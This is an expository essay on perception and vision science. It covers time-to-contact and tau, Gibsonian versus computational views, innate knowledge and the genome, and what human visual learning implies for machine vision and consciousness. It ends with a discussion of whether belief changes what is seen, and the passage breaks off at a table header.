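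Other results count against tau. Smeets, Brenner and colleagues (1996), in *Is judging time-to-contact based on 'tau'?*, showed 12 people two squares moving toward a bar from opposite sides. The squares vanished before reaching it, and people adjusted one so that both would have arrived at the same moment. A drifting background made one square look slower than it was and the other look faster, without changing their apparent distances. The drift should have had no effect if people relied on an optical ratio like tau, but should have produced an error of 1 on the experimenters' scale if they divided the distance they saw by the speed they saw. The error was 0.80. But these squares moved sideways, and a drifting background hardly changes the apparent speed of an object coming toward the viewer, so the experiment does not test Lee's original case.

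Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, propose that catchers use priors about gravity and the size of the ball. Their simulations show that these priors would make the task much simpler, but they don't show that people use them.

An observer who relies on tau behaves as if things approach at a constant speed, and this looks very much like using a prior. Warren answers that such constraints are facts about the environment, and that a visual system can be tuned to them without representing them, as a fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics. One of his own examples makes the difference between such tuning and a prior seem small. An African fish that senses objects by their effect on its electric field judges distance from a ratio that works for most objects, but it confuses a metal sphere 3 centimetres away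 with a cube at 4.5 centimetres because both have the same effect. Warren points out that perfect metal spheres are rare where the fish lives. A Bayesian would likewise say of any illusion that the conditions producing it are rare. If a prior may be just the way some cells connect, much of this disagreement is about whether to call such tuning knowledge.

### Ullman's reply

Even if the information is in the light, an animal still has to extract it. This was the core of the vision scientist Shimon Ullman's reply in *Against Direct Perception* (1980), which defended the view that mental processes are computations on internal representations. To use tau, a visual system has to register how large an image is and how fast it is growing, and then relate the two. Gibson compared the process to a tuning fork resonating, which the philosopher Frances Egan, in *Vision*, calls "little more than a metaphor".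 She adds in his defence that he could leave the mechanism to physiologists, as long as it involves no inference or memory. Some neurons in the pigeon's brain may signal time to contact in the way tau predicts, according to *Interception of vertically approaching objects* (2023). Either side could accept such neurons, since they would be detectors of the sort Gibson needs and would still have to combine their inputs somehow.

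Ullman agreed that moving images are rich in information. In 1979 he proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the three-dimensional arrangement of the points if the object is rigid. A visual system that used this result would rely on a built-in assumption that objects are rigid, so it would probably get the shape of a wobbling jelly wrong. It would also have to do a fair amount of calculation, but it would need no memory of particular objects.

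*A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (Tsao and Tsao, 2022) turned Gibson's theory into mathematics and then into a program. Two nearby views of one continuous surface can be stretched to match each other, like a rubber sheet. At the edge of an object, the match fails on one side because a strip of background appears or disappears. The program uses that failure to tell real edges from painted ones, and it links views of an object over time if they overlap. On a computer-generated video of 160 frames, it separated and tracked four objects that bent, turned and passed behind each other. It made 13 segmentation errors, all of which disappeared once it linked the frames.

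Nobody trained this program, so its success supports Gibson's view. But it assumes that the world consists of smooth, textured surfaces, and it does a great deal of computation. Tsao and Tsao also think learning will almost certainly be essential for real video, which is noisy and includes thin things like chair legs.

In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also object that unless Gibson limits what can count as information that animals pick up directly, his theory can explain any successful act of seeing by supposing that some pattern in the light specified what was seen. The theory is therefore easiest to test through particular proposals such as tau, although if one fails, a follower of Gibson can still look for a better variable.

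### Spelke and core knowledge

Spelke hypothesizes that infants start with "core knowledge", a few built-in systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. The system for objects follows three principles. Cohesion means that an object holds together and moves as a whole. Continuity means that it travels along an unbroken path. Contact means that one object affects another's motion only by touching it. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics* illustrates the difference contact can make: a ball inside a cup moves when the cup moves, while a ball behind the cup probably stays where it is.

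The main argument that these principles are built in is that an infant's input is too sparse and noisy to teach them. Continuity is hard to learn from images because a toy disappears from view whenever someone walks in front of it. Judging by the images alone, an infant could conclude that things go out of existence many times a day. Cohesion is also hard to learn, because a cup touching a plate of the same colour may have no visible boundary, while a striped ball has several boundaries that don't separate objects. To learn that objects persist, an infant would first have to pick out objects, and that seems to require the principles themselves.

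Gibson's ideas challenge this argument. Tsao and Tsao show that motion contains a great deal of information about where one surface ends and another begins, so the infant's input is less sparse than a set of snapshots would be. Toys also come back into view, usually where they were or further along their path, so a learner that tries to predict what it will see next would do better by treating them as persisting. Whether real infant input is good enough is a quantitative question that thought experiments can't answer. The argument would be much weaker if a learner with no built-in notion of an object acquired all three principles from the video a baby receives.

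Some of the evidence that much of vision is given in advance is weaker than it looks. *Are prime numbers special?* describes core knowledge systems as ancient, because researchers have found them in different human cultures and in a variety of animals. But solid objects hold together in every culture, so people would agree about cohesion even if each had learned it. Late appearance doesn't settle whether an ability is learned, either. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* argues that keeping a hidden object in mind is not innate, since infants acquire the ability at around 5 months, but an inherited ability could also take 5 months to mature.

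### Innate content and innate machinery

The knowledge that objects continue to exist while hidden would be innate content if infants had it without learning it. Innate machinery is a mechanism for learning, or for using what has been learned, that does not itself have to be learned. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of "place cells" in rats, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. Pups form a map out of these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that they inherit the tendency to make maps rather than a map of any particular place.

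Most current disputes are about how much content, meaning information about the world, people inherit, because nobody can seriously defend a learner without machinery. Zador cites a theorem that no learning method does well on every possible kind of data, so any useful learner has an inductive bias. Spelke's principles are claims about content. Researchers who train networks on infant-like video usually build in machinery and hope that the network will learn the content. A network called the Zero-shot World Model is an example of this mixed position.

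Raising animals in different surroundings can help tell inherited content from machinery, because only machinery should lead to different conclusions in different places. Hershberger's chickens grew up with light from below but still treated it as coming from above, which fits inherited content.

The line between built-in machinery and built-in knowledge isn't always sharp, and it matters less the more closely the machinery is tailored to one kind of world. A convolutional network is designed to apply the same filters across the whole image, which has the same effect as knowing that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The rigidity assumption in Ullman's calculation is similar.

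### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

People sometimes argue that there can't be much innate knowledge because there isn't room for it in the genome. Zador supplies the figures. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which can store 2 bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

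10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude. The small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the same calculation gives about 58,000 bits. Worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

The argument rules out a genome that lists a person's connections one by one, but not innate abilities, and Zador himself thinks most animal behaviour is innate. A genome can contain rules instead of a list. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule, but it would wire up a grid of any size. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) applies this idea to artificial networks by compressing a network's weights into a much smaller "genome". A network unpacked from this genome performs well before any training.

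The argument also doesn't rule out innate content, which may take up very little space in the genome. For example, the assumption that light comes from above could be a slight imbalance in how some cells connect. The figures make it implausible that people inherit detailed knowledge of thousands of kinds of object. But they don't show that experience supplies everything missing from the genome, because rules applied repeatedly and chance could also determine many connections.

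Zador argues that many animals have too little time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice provide stronger evidence. When reared by foster mothers of another species, they still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, which they can't have copied. But Zador calls humans an outlier, with a longer period of immaturity than perhaps any other animal, so the argument from lack of time is weakest for human vision.

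### Activity before sight

Wiring rules can also use activity that the nervous system generates itself. Before an animal can see, bursts of firing called retinal waves sweep across its retina about once a minute. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* lists chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets among the animals that have them.

During a wave, neighbouring cells in the retina fire at nearly the same time, and distant ones fire at different times. If a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together, a brain cell that starts with inputs from all over the retina will keep a cluster from one small area, because those inputs arrive together, and lose the others. Repeated across many cells, this produces an orderly map of the retina in the brain. It can also separate the inputs from the two eyes, whose waves rarely coincide. Feller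 (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, explains that disrupting the waves prevents the connections from the two eyes from separating normally, but adds that researchers still need to work out which features of the activity matter.

An experiment on mice separates the effect of waves from that of sight. Some cells in the retina respond only to motion in one direction. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development* reports that the layout of these preferences matures normally in mice without visual experience. In mice that lacked the usual waves during the first week after birth, however, sensitivity to horizontal motion almost disappeared, although the cells were present and still responded to light. The researchers tested three explanations for this effect and could not confirm any of them. These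 mice were missing a receptor, and its absence may have had effects besides the loss of the usual waves.

In mice, most of this activity happens after birth, because their eyelids don't open until about day 14. Much of the argument about human fetuses is inferred from other mammals.

A brain that adjusts its connections in response to retinal waves is learning in the engineer's sense, even in the dark. A newborn's abilities therefore need not come from heredity alone, although *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* recounts that researchers once assumed they did. Because the animal's own body produces the waves, the animal can learn from them which of its retinal cells are neighbours, but not about cups or overhead light.

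This fits what *Development of visual object recognition* (Ayzenberg and Behrmann, 2023) reports about the brain in early life. In newborn monkeys, the primary visual cortex already responds selectively to tilted edges and to differences between the two eyes' views. Higher areas respond inconsistently to faces and other categories for several months. An empiricist can attribute that delay to missing experience, and a nativist to slow growth. Both could also accept that waves helped to organise the early areas, the empiricist because the brain adapted to its input, and the nativist because that input was also inherited.

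## What people conclude about machines from the role of experience

People who argue about machine vision often start from the claim that humans learn to see. Some use it to defend machines, saying that a network and a brain both depend on past data. Others use it to explain why a child needs so few examples, or to argue that photographs are the wrong kind of experience to learn from.

### Parity

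Critics of neural networks often complain that a network only matches its training data. The parity argument replies that people are in the same position:

1. Human vision results from fitting a brain to past data.
2. Machine vision results from fitting a network to past data.
3. People really do see, even though their vision has this origin.
4. Therefore "it only matches its training data" is no special objection to machines.

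In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) defend the claims about brains and networks. In what they call direct fit, a learner gradually adjusts a huge number of connections until its answers are useful, without working out the rules that produced the data. Such a learner is good at interpolation (handling new cases that fall among those it has already seen) but bad at extrapolation (handling cases outside that range).

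They demonstrated this by training a network to give the height of a sine wave at any position x. The network had three inner layers of 300 units, which makes 300 + 300² + 300² + 300 = 180,600 weights, for a curve that a formula can describe with a single number. It trained on 10,000 examples with x between −5 and 5. On new positions within that range it was as accurate as the formula, but outside the range its answers were poor. They then replaced the wave outside the original range with an arbitrary wandering line and trained the network on 30,000 examples between −15 and 15. The network learned the whole curve, which the sine formula could not have described. If the world is more like the wandering line than the wave, broad experience may be more useful than a simple rule.

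Hasson and colleagues' main example from vision is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It scores between 95 and 99% on common tests and can recognise people who were not in its training data. They argue that the same network would do badly with East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. People have a similar weakness with kinds of faces they have rarely seen, called the "other-race effect". Hasson and colleagues also predict that a network trained on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would perform more like a human, though they did not test this.

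The complaint about training data also conflates memorising examples with learning something about what they show. Hasson and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on a set of photographs and trained a network on the result. The network memorised nearly all the wrong labels and was useless on new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same network again got nearly all its training photographs right, but it could also label new ones.

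The parity argument doesn't require people to learn their priors within a lifetime. Hasson and colleagues describe evolution as another blind fitting process and accept that no brain starts out blank. If natural selection gave people the assumption that light comes from above, it still comes from fitting past data. A nativist can therefore accept the argument, although "fitting" then covers nearly every way an organism could come to suit its surroundings.

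The argument can't show that people and networks process images in the same way. The sine formula and the network work completely differently, but their answers are almost identical between −5 and 5, so someone who tested them only in that range would never discover the difference. At 10 their answers differ. A person and a network could likewise agree about ordinary photographs but disagree about unusual ones. Hasson and colleagues themselves say that brains and networks differ in their wiring, their learning rules and the goals they learn to meet, and that people can also reason explicitly about rules, which goes beyond interpolation.

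Pandey and colleagues compared networks with newborn chicks and concluded that direct fit is a "viable strategy" for learning to see, not that chicks use it. The parity argument works against anyone who thinks that dependence on past data is itself the problem, but not against a critic who has found a particular kind of image that networks misread and people don't.

### The head start

Someone who sees an unfamiliar kitchen gadget once can usually recognise it again from another angle. Networks have often needed thousands of labelled examples to learn a category, and this looks like evidence that people are much better learners. The head-start argument says that the comparison is unfair:

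1. A person who learns a new object from one example has already spent years looking at other things.
2. Those years make the new object much easier to learn.
3. A network that starts from random weights has had no such preparation.
4. Therefore the number of examples each one needs for the new object is not a fair measure of how well it learns.

Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, propose that human infants stay helpless because they are doing something like pre-training. In pre-training, engineers train a large network on unlabelled data before giving it any particular task. This produces a foundation model, which can then learn many tasks from few examples. A traditional explanation for infants' helplessness is that they are born before their brains are ready, because their large heads have to pass through a narrow pelvis. Cusack and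 colleagues challenge this with a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal. Human birth comes fairly late in the sequence, and a newborn human's brain is further along than a newborn mouse's.

FaceNet illustrates why this works. The network reduces each photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128. Training adjusts the weights so that these 128-number descriptions are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. After that, one photograph of a stranger is enough to start recognising them, because the program only has to measure how close the description of a new photograph is to that of the old one. Training on millions of other people has already made the descriptions less sensitive to a change of lighting than to a change in the shape of a face.

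The theory about infants is still a hypothesis. Cusack and colleagues themselves point out that macaques have a shorter helpless period but seem to represent objects in much the same way as people. A long infancy may therefore be unnecessary for that part of vision. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has a rival theory, which compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method of searching for a good solution by taking large random steps at first and smaller ones later. Both theories imply that an early period without clear goals is useful, but only Cusack and colleagues predict that learning changes from self-supervised to labelled as helplessness ends.

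The conclusion about fairness holds even if this theory is wrong, because it depends only on the weaker claim that people come to the new object prepared, and they might have inherited some of that preparation. Where the preparation came from does matter to an engineer who wants to close the gap between machines and people, because a machine that lacks experience needs better training data, while one that lacks what people inherit needs a better design.

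The head-start argument applies only to networks that start untrained, and many no longer do. In *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026), the psychologist Chen Yu contrasts an algorithm that sees thousands of labelled cars with a child who plays with a toy police car and then recognises a real one in the street. The argument applies to this comparison if the algorithm starts untrained. But a foundation model has had long preparation too, so any advantage the child still has needs another explanation. Cusack and colleagues estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data than such models, so the machine may be the one with the head start when the whole history of both is counted.

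### A different kind of experience

One explanation for the child's advantage is that a child's experience is better rather than longer. The difference argument takes this up:

1. Human vision develops through experience that is active, bodily, multisensory and social.
2. Some of what this experience teaches is missing from collections of images.
3. More images of the same kind would not supply it.
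4. Therefore a network that learns from images alone will lack part of what human vision has.

Several researchers support versions of this. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleague Michael Gasser drew six lessons from babies for building intelligent machines, including that a machine should use several senses at once, have a body, explore, and learn from other people. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë went further in 2001, proposing that seeing is knowing how one's sensory input changes as one moves. On this view, someone who sees a cup as solid knows, in a practical way, that leaning left will bring more of its left side into view.

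Gopnik emphasises that children experiment on the world, and she doubts that current AI systems are agents. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she thinks the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life, is the wrong story to tell about them. She prefers the tale of stone soup, in which a traveller promises soup from a stone and the villagers supply the ingredients.

Yu's laboratory has some evidence that acting helps children learn. His team put eye trackers on toddlers and parents while they read a picture book together. The children's own pointing did more than their parents' to organise attention and to make clear which picture a word referred to, and the children learned words more efficiently when they led. Yu says that children's actions "help create the right information to learn from". This study was about learning words, though, and a child can presumably see a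 picture without knowing the word for it.

Actual size is a clearer example of something that images leave out. The ambiguity between a small, near, slow ball and a large, distant, fast one also affects whole scenes. A film of a street can match, frame for frame, a film of a half-size model of the street shot with the camera moving at half the speed. A million more such films would not remove the uncertainty about size. An animal that knows how fast it is walking can work out the distances from optic flow at once.

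But an animal's own movement is not the only source of the one length or speed that is missing here. A second camera at a known distance from the first could also supply it, as could the knowledge that most doors are about two metres high. The example supports the claim that some experience contains information that images lack, but it doesn't show that only a body can provide that information. Cusack and colleagues report cases where acting from the start is a disadvantage. Simulated robots that learned to walk by trial and error had to start again to learn another movement, while robots that first watched without acting could adapt to many tasks. In animals, the usual evidence that action matters comes from kittens that were moved about passively by other kittens.

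Adding another source of information doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested networks that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In some training scenes, the layout of the objects already showed which task to do. When the experimenters changed the instruction in those scenes, one network never did the task they asked for, although it succeeded on 97% of trials in scenes where only the instruction identified the task. Conversely, a visual marker that identified the task in every training image had no effect on what the network learned, because the instruction was already enough. A child who can rearrange the objects and see what happens is less likely to keep relying on such a coincidence, which may be the best reason to think that exploring matters.

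Even if the premises are true, they don't show that a machine with a different history fails to see. Xie and Alanwar mention a useful comparison with people who were born blind and learned from language what animals look like. What these people know mostly agrees with what sighted people know, and differs mainly on colour. Researchers found this limited gap by testing people's knowledge. A claim that networks lack something because they have no bodies needs the same kind of test, for one ability at a time.

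O'Regan and Noë's theory doesn't rule out machines seeing in principle. One of their own examples was a missile guidance system, which must respond correctly to how its view of a target changes as it turns and speeds up.

### Swampman and what a state is about

Some philosophers think that history matters in a deeper way, because it determines what a state in a brain or a machine represents. A frog, for example, snaps at small, dark, moving things. Certain cells in its visual system respond as strongly to a pellet that an experimenter flicks past as they do to a passing fly. If the response means "fly", the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if it means "small dark thing", the frog is right both times. Nothing about the cells at that moment seems to determine which meaning is correct.

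In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan developed an answer that depends on a signal's history. Frogs have these cells because earlier frogs got food by snapping when the cells responded. The response's function is therefore to guide the frog to food, and when the cells respond to the pellet, they make an error. A signal can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, and the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms.

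Fred Dretske also based representation on function, but gave learning a larger role. He argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state comes to represent something when an animal learns to act on that state because it indicates that thing. He later added that evolution also gives the senses functions.

Donald Davidson tested the role of history with a story he published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson said that the copy could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that it could not mean anything by the word "house". On Millikan's theory, Swampman's visual states at first represent nothing, although its brain processes light exactly as Davidson's did.

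Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject such theories. Swampman would step around a chair in his path, and it is hard to believe that nothing in his head is about the chair. Dretske defended the result by imagining a storm in a scrapyard that assembles a copy of his car. If the needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" never moves, the gauge isn't broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of measuring fuel. How convincing this is probably depends on whether one thinks that seeing a chair depends on history, as having a function does, or only on present physical makeup, as having a shape does.

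Unlike Swampman, a trained network has its present weights because they reduced its errors during training, and a theory based on history could accept this as a source of functions. It is harder to say what those functions are. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stood on grass. A unit that responds to cows in fields reduced the errors, but it's unclear whether its function is to detect cows or to detect cows together with grass, so it's also unclear whether the unit makes a mistake when it doesn't respond to a cow on a beach.

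If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights, the new network would answer each image just as the original does. According to these theories, its states would still represent nothing. History can therefore change what a state is about without changing what the machine does, so no performance test could detect the difference. These theories also give no general advantage to people over machines, or to learning over inheritance.

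### Hinton's prism and Seth's reply

"Seeing" can also mean having a conscious experience of a scene. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks conscious machines already exist. University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton's lecture on AI* (2025) recounts one of his examples. Someone puts a prism in front of an AI system's camera and asks it where an object is. The object is straight ahead, but the prism bends the light, so the system gets the direction wrong. When it learns about the prism, it says it "had a subjective experience that the object was off to one side".

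Hinton argues that the system is using these words the way people do. NetEase reports that he compares it with a drunk person who sees little pink elephants. He thinks philosophers are wrong to look for inner elephants made of some mysterious substance, because the person is only saying "my perceptual system is lying to me". His explanation resembles Helmholtz's account of the glow you see when you press on your eye.

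This is a plausible description of how people report illusions. The example will not persuade someone who thinks experience involves more than such a report, because a program could identify and describe its own error without feeling anything. The reply's wording is also weak evidence, since chatbots are trained on human writing, which includes many similar descriptions of illusions.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, starts from a similar view of perception but reaches a different conclusion. He accepts that people perceive the brain's best guesses about the world, and calls perception a "controlled hallucination". But he thinks the brain's main job is to keep a body alive, and that it predicts heart rate and blood oxygen in order to control them. In his account, this activity is continuous with the chemistry that keeps each cell going. A computer could simulate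 it, he argues, without experiencing anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

In his essay, Seth also answers another argument Hinton has used, which imagines replacing a brain's neurons with silicon parts that behave identically. If the person stayed conscious throughout, consciousness would not depend on biology. Seth replies that no perfect replacement is possible, because some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, which silicon doesn't produce. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it may not defeat the thought experiment, because a device might copy the timing of those signals even though it had no waste to clear.

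Seth says he has no decisive argument for the importance of life, and that his is a minority view. His theory also seems to apply more directly to moods, which are obviously connected to the state of the body, than to the look of a coffee cup. AI researchers are divided too. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

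Evidence about priors can't settle this disagreement, because Hinton and Seth both accept that perception goes beyond the input by using assumptions about the world. They disagree about whether this is enough for experience or has to happen in a living body. If the assumption that light comes from above turned out to be innate, an engineer could still build it into a machine, and the same question would arise. If children were found to learn it by walking around in sunlight, Hinton could point out that networks also learn such assumptions, and Seth could reply that children, unlike networks, are alive.

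## Whether knowledge changes what is seen or only what is judged

The assumptions that Hinton and Seth have in mind need not include a person's beliefs, since you can know that a shaded disc is flat and still see a bump. The debate about cognitive penetration is over whether what people see is normally independent of what they believe in this way. The question is whether an object can look different to two people because they believe, want or know different things at that moment, even if they look at it from the same place, in the same light, and pay attention to the same part of it.

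### Learning to see over weeks and years

Long training is a separate matter, and few people doubt that it can change vision. The philosopher Susanna Siegel imagines someone hired to cut down all the pine trees in a mixed wood. At first, someone else has to point out the pines. After some weeks the pines stand out at once, and Siegel thinks they now look different. If she is right, weeks of looking produced the change, and just telling a newcomer which trees are pines would not have the same effect.

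Mary Peterson and Bradley Gibson separated this kind of learning from knowledge. When a black area and a white area share a border, people usually see one as a shape and the other as background. They tend to see the side with a familiar outline, such as the profile of a woman in a skirt, as the shape. Turning the picture upside down removes this preference, even in people who know what the upside-down shape is. Firestone and Scholl argue in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that experience has made the visual system more sensitive to certain contours, and that knowing what the shape represents plays no part.

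Some expertise consists of knowing where to look. Professional chick sexers sort day-old chicks into males and females by small differences that novices miss. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar briefly instructed novices on which spot to look at and what shape to look for, after which the novices sorted photographs about as well as professionals. This knowledge probably helped by directing their attention to the right place rather than by changing how that place looked.

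Philosophers use "diachronic penetration" for the gradual effects of a person's past on what they see, and "synchronic penetration" for the effects of what they believe now. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, point out that theories of a closed visual system usually allow for diachronic penetration, so evidence of slow learning doesn't count against them.

### Is vision closed to belief?

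In 1983 Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains modules, specialised systems that can use only a limited range of information. Vision was his main example, and the Müller-Lyer illusion was one of his main pieces of evidence. In this figure, two lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outward. The line with the fins looks longer, even after you have measured both. Fodor argued that if vision could use everything a person knows, knowing that the lines are equal should make them look equal.

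He also thought a closed system would be useful because it would be faster than one that consulted every belief, and because an animal that saw what it expected to see would be slow to notice a predator. In science, if a theory changed how the results of an experiment looked, supporters of rival theories could not settle their disagreement by looking.

Zenon Pylyshyn defended the narrower claim that beliefs do not alter processing within an early stage of vision. He accepted that they can affect processing before this stage, by directing attention, and after it, when people recognise and judge what they see. This claim is easier to defend, but conscious experience might depend partly on the later stages. Firestone and Scholl therefore defend a bolder claim, which covers how things consciously look.

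On the other side, the philosopher Andy Clark relies on predictive processing, the theory that each level of the brain sends predictions to the level below. If this is right, he has written, the line between thinking and seeing becomes "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that a system that reduces its prediction errors should use any knowledge that helps, including words. He and Emily Ward used flashing patterns to keep pictures out of people's awareness, and found that hearing the word "kangaroo" made people better at detecting a hidden picture of a kangaroo.

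Siegel imagines a case in which Jill believes that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry. If she then takes his expression as evidence that he is angry, she is relying on her own belief without knowing it. If beliefs can change what people see in this way, they could make sight a worse guide to the world in some cases, although training can make it a better one.

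Predictive processing doesn't by itself settle whether knowledge changes what is seen, because the predictions could all come from within the visual system. For example, an assumption within that system that things move slowly can affect apparent speed without the viewer having any opinion about speeds. The connections that run from higher brain areas to lower ones don't settle the question either. Firestone and Scholl accept that these connections exist, but most brain areas do several jobs, so it is hard to tell from the connections which mental process is influencing which.

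### El Greco's canvas

Experimenters have reported effects of belief and desire on sight since at least 1947, when Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was stronger in poor children. Later researchers could reproduce this only when people judged the coins from memory. Interest faded and then returned, and Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported similar effects. They argue that none of these papers is convincing, because the same six problems recur.

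One problem is that researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts one, but rarely check that it disappears where the theory predicts none. Firestone and Scholl illustrate this with the painter El Greco, who gave his figures strangely long bodies. People once suggested that he had an eye defect that stretched the world vertically. If the defect made everything look a fifth taller, a man 100 units tall would look 120 units tall to him. But the canvas would look stretched too, so a painted figure 100 units tall would also look 120 units tall and match the man. The two distortions would cancel, and El Greco would have painted people with normal proportions.

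The same reasoning applies to a report that people see a room as darker after thinking about something unethical they have done. In the original study, participants rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with a set of grey patches. If guilt makes everything look darker, it should darken the patches too, and participants who thought about an unethical act should choose the same patch as anyone else, but they still chose a darker one.

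In another study, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged the gap between two poles to be narrower, supposedly because the rod made it harder to walk through. They gave their answers by telling an experimenter how far to extend a tape measure. Firestone and Scholl had the experimenter adjust a second pair of poles instead. If the rod changed how gaps looked, both gaps should have looked narrower and the effect should have vanished, but it didn't. Later experiments traced it to people's guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

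This reasoning works only if the distortion affects the measuring device as much as the thing measured. That is a fair assumption when comparing two similar gaps, but a less safe one when comparing a room with a small grey patch, since someone could claim that guilt darkens surroundings but not samples held up for comparison.

The other five problems are more familiar. One is that effects on judgement can look like effects on sight. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target said the target was further away, but when Woods and colleagues asked how far away it "visually appears", the effect disappeared. It returned when they asked how far away the target felt, taking everything into account. Another problem is that people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Hills seemed steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but not when Frank Durgin and colleagues told them that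 the backpack held monitoring equipment.

Sometimes the pictures differ in ways the experimenters did not intend. In a well-known demonstration, a Black face looks darker than a White face with the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two pictures until most viewers thought both faces were of the same race, and one still looked darker, so the pattern of light and shade can make one face look darker on its own. They accept that race could still contribute to the original effect.

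Shifts of attention also make it hard to tell whether knowledge changes what people see. People can choose which way to see a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box with two possible fronts, but they seem to do it by attending to a different corner.

The last problem is that some of these effects may come from memory. In one study, people identified briefly flashed words more accurately when the words related to morality. But words like "illegal" and "justice" are also related to each other, so each could have made the next easier to recall. Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words for clothes. They would similarly say that in Lupyan's kangaroo experiment, the spoken word brings the animal's appearance to mind, which helps people recognise faint traces of the picture.

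Lupyan replied that calling an effect "just" attention or "just" memory does not show that it leaves perception unchanged, because knowledge may change what people see through attention or memory. Clark made a related point about attention, which in predictive processing adjusts how much weight the brain gives each prediction error. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention may sometimes help shape what people see, and say that their objection concerns only simple shifts of focus. They also admit that they have fewer test cases for attention than for the other problems on their list. The list is a good reason to distrust any reported effect that nobody has checked for these problems, but it can't rule out effects that nobody has yet tested properly.

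### The grey banana

The best candidate for a real effect on what is seen has been memory colour, the colour people remember a familiar object as having. Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006), in *Memory modulates color appearance*, showed 14 people photographs of fruit on a grey background and asked them to adjust the colour until the fruit looked grey. They overshot, making a banana slightly blue and giving other fruits a tinge of the opposite of their natural colour. When the same people adjusted a plain disc or a patch of random dots, their settings were close to true grey.

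Hansen and colleagues measured the effect by dividing how far people went past grey by the distance from grey to the fruit's natural colour. The average was about 8%, ranging from 4% to 13% for different fruits, and all 14 people showed the effect. The researchers concluded that a truly grey banana looks slightly yellow, so people add blue to cancel the yellow. In their view, knowing that bananas are yellow influences vision, much as the assumption that light comes from above does.

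This work avoids many of the faults on Firestone and Scholl's list, and the laboratory that did it replied that none of them applied. But Valenti and Firestone, in *Finding the “odd one out”* (2019), were suspicious of the size of the effect. A later study with photographs of bananas put it at 22%, which would make a grey banana look about a fifth as colourful as a ripe one, yet most people who look at a grey banana see grey. "Grey" also covers a range of shades, so someone asked to remove the yellow from a banana might go a little too far to be safe.

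Valenti and Firestone therefore designed a test in which nobody had to name or produce a colour. They used pictures from an earlier online study by Christoph Witzel, in which people tended to choose a bluish banana over a grey one when asked which was grey. The blue matched the shade people had produced when trying to make a banana grey. In one trial, people saw a grey disc, a bluish banana and an equally bluish disc, and picked the one whose colour differed from the other two. If the banana's blue exactly cancels an imagined yellow, the banana should look grey and the bluish disc should stand out.

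Only 1.4% of the 148 people in the main analysis chose the bluish disc, while 68.9% chose the grey disc, which is correct if people see the colours as they are. The remaining 29.7% chose the banana, perhaps because they could see no difference in colour and picked the odd shape instead. The results were much the same in a second experiment, where people also had to remember where the bananas had been so that they could not ignore what the objects were.

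However, if memory moved the banana's apparent colour less than halfway from the bluish disc's colour to the grey disc's, the banana would still look closer to the bluish disc, and the grey disc would still be the odd one out. The experiment therefore counts against a shift big enough to explain how people adjusted the banana, but it could have missed a faint tinge of yellow.

Valenti and Firestone also repeated a 1965 experiment in which people adjusted a background to match an orange-red shape. In the original, people chose a redder background for a heart than for shapes with no usual colour. In the repeat, the background could be a heart or a rectangle. The table gives the average error toward red, in degrees of hue, for 363 people.

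| Shape to match | Rectangular background | Heart-shaped background |
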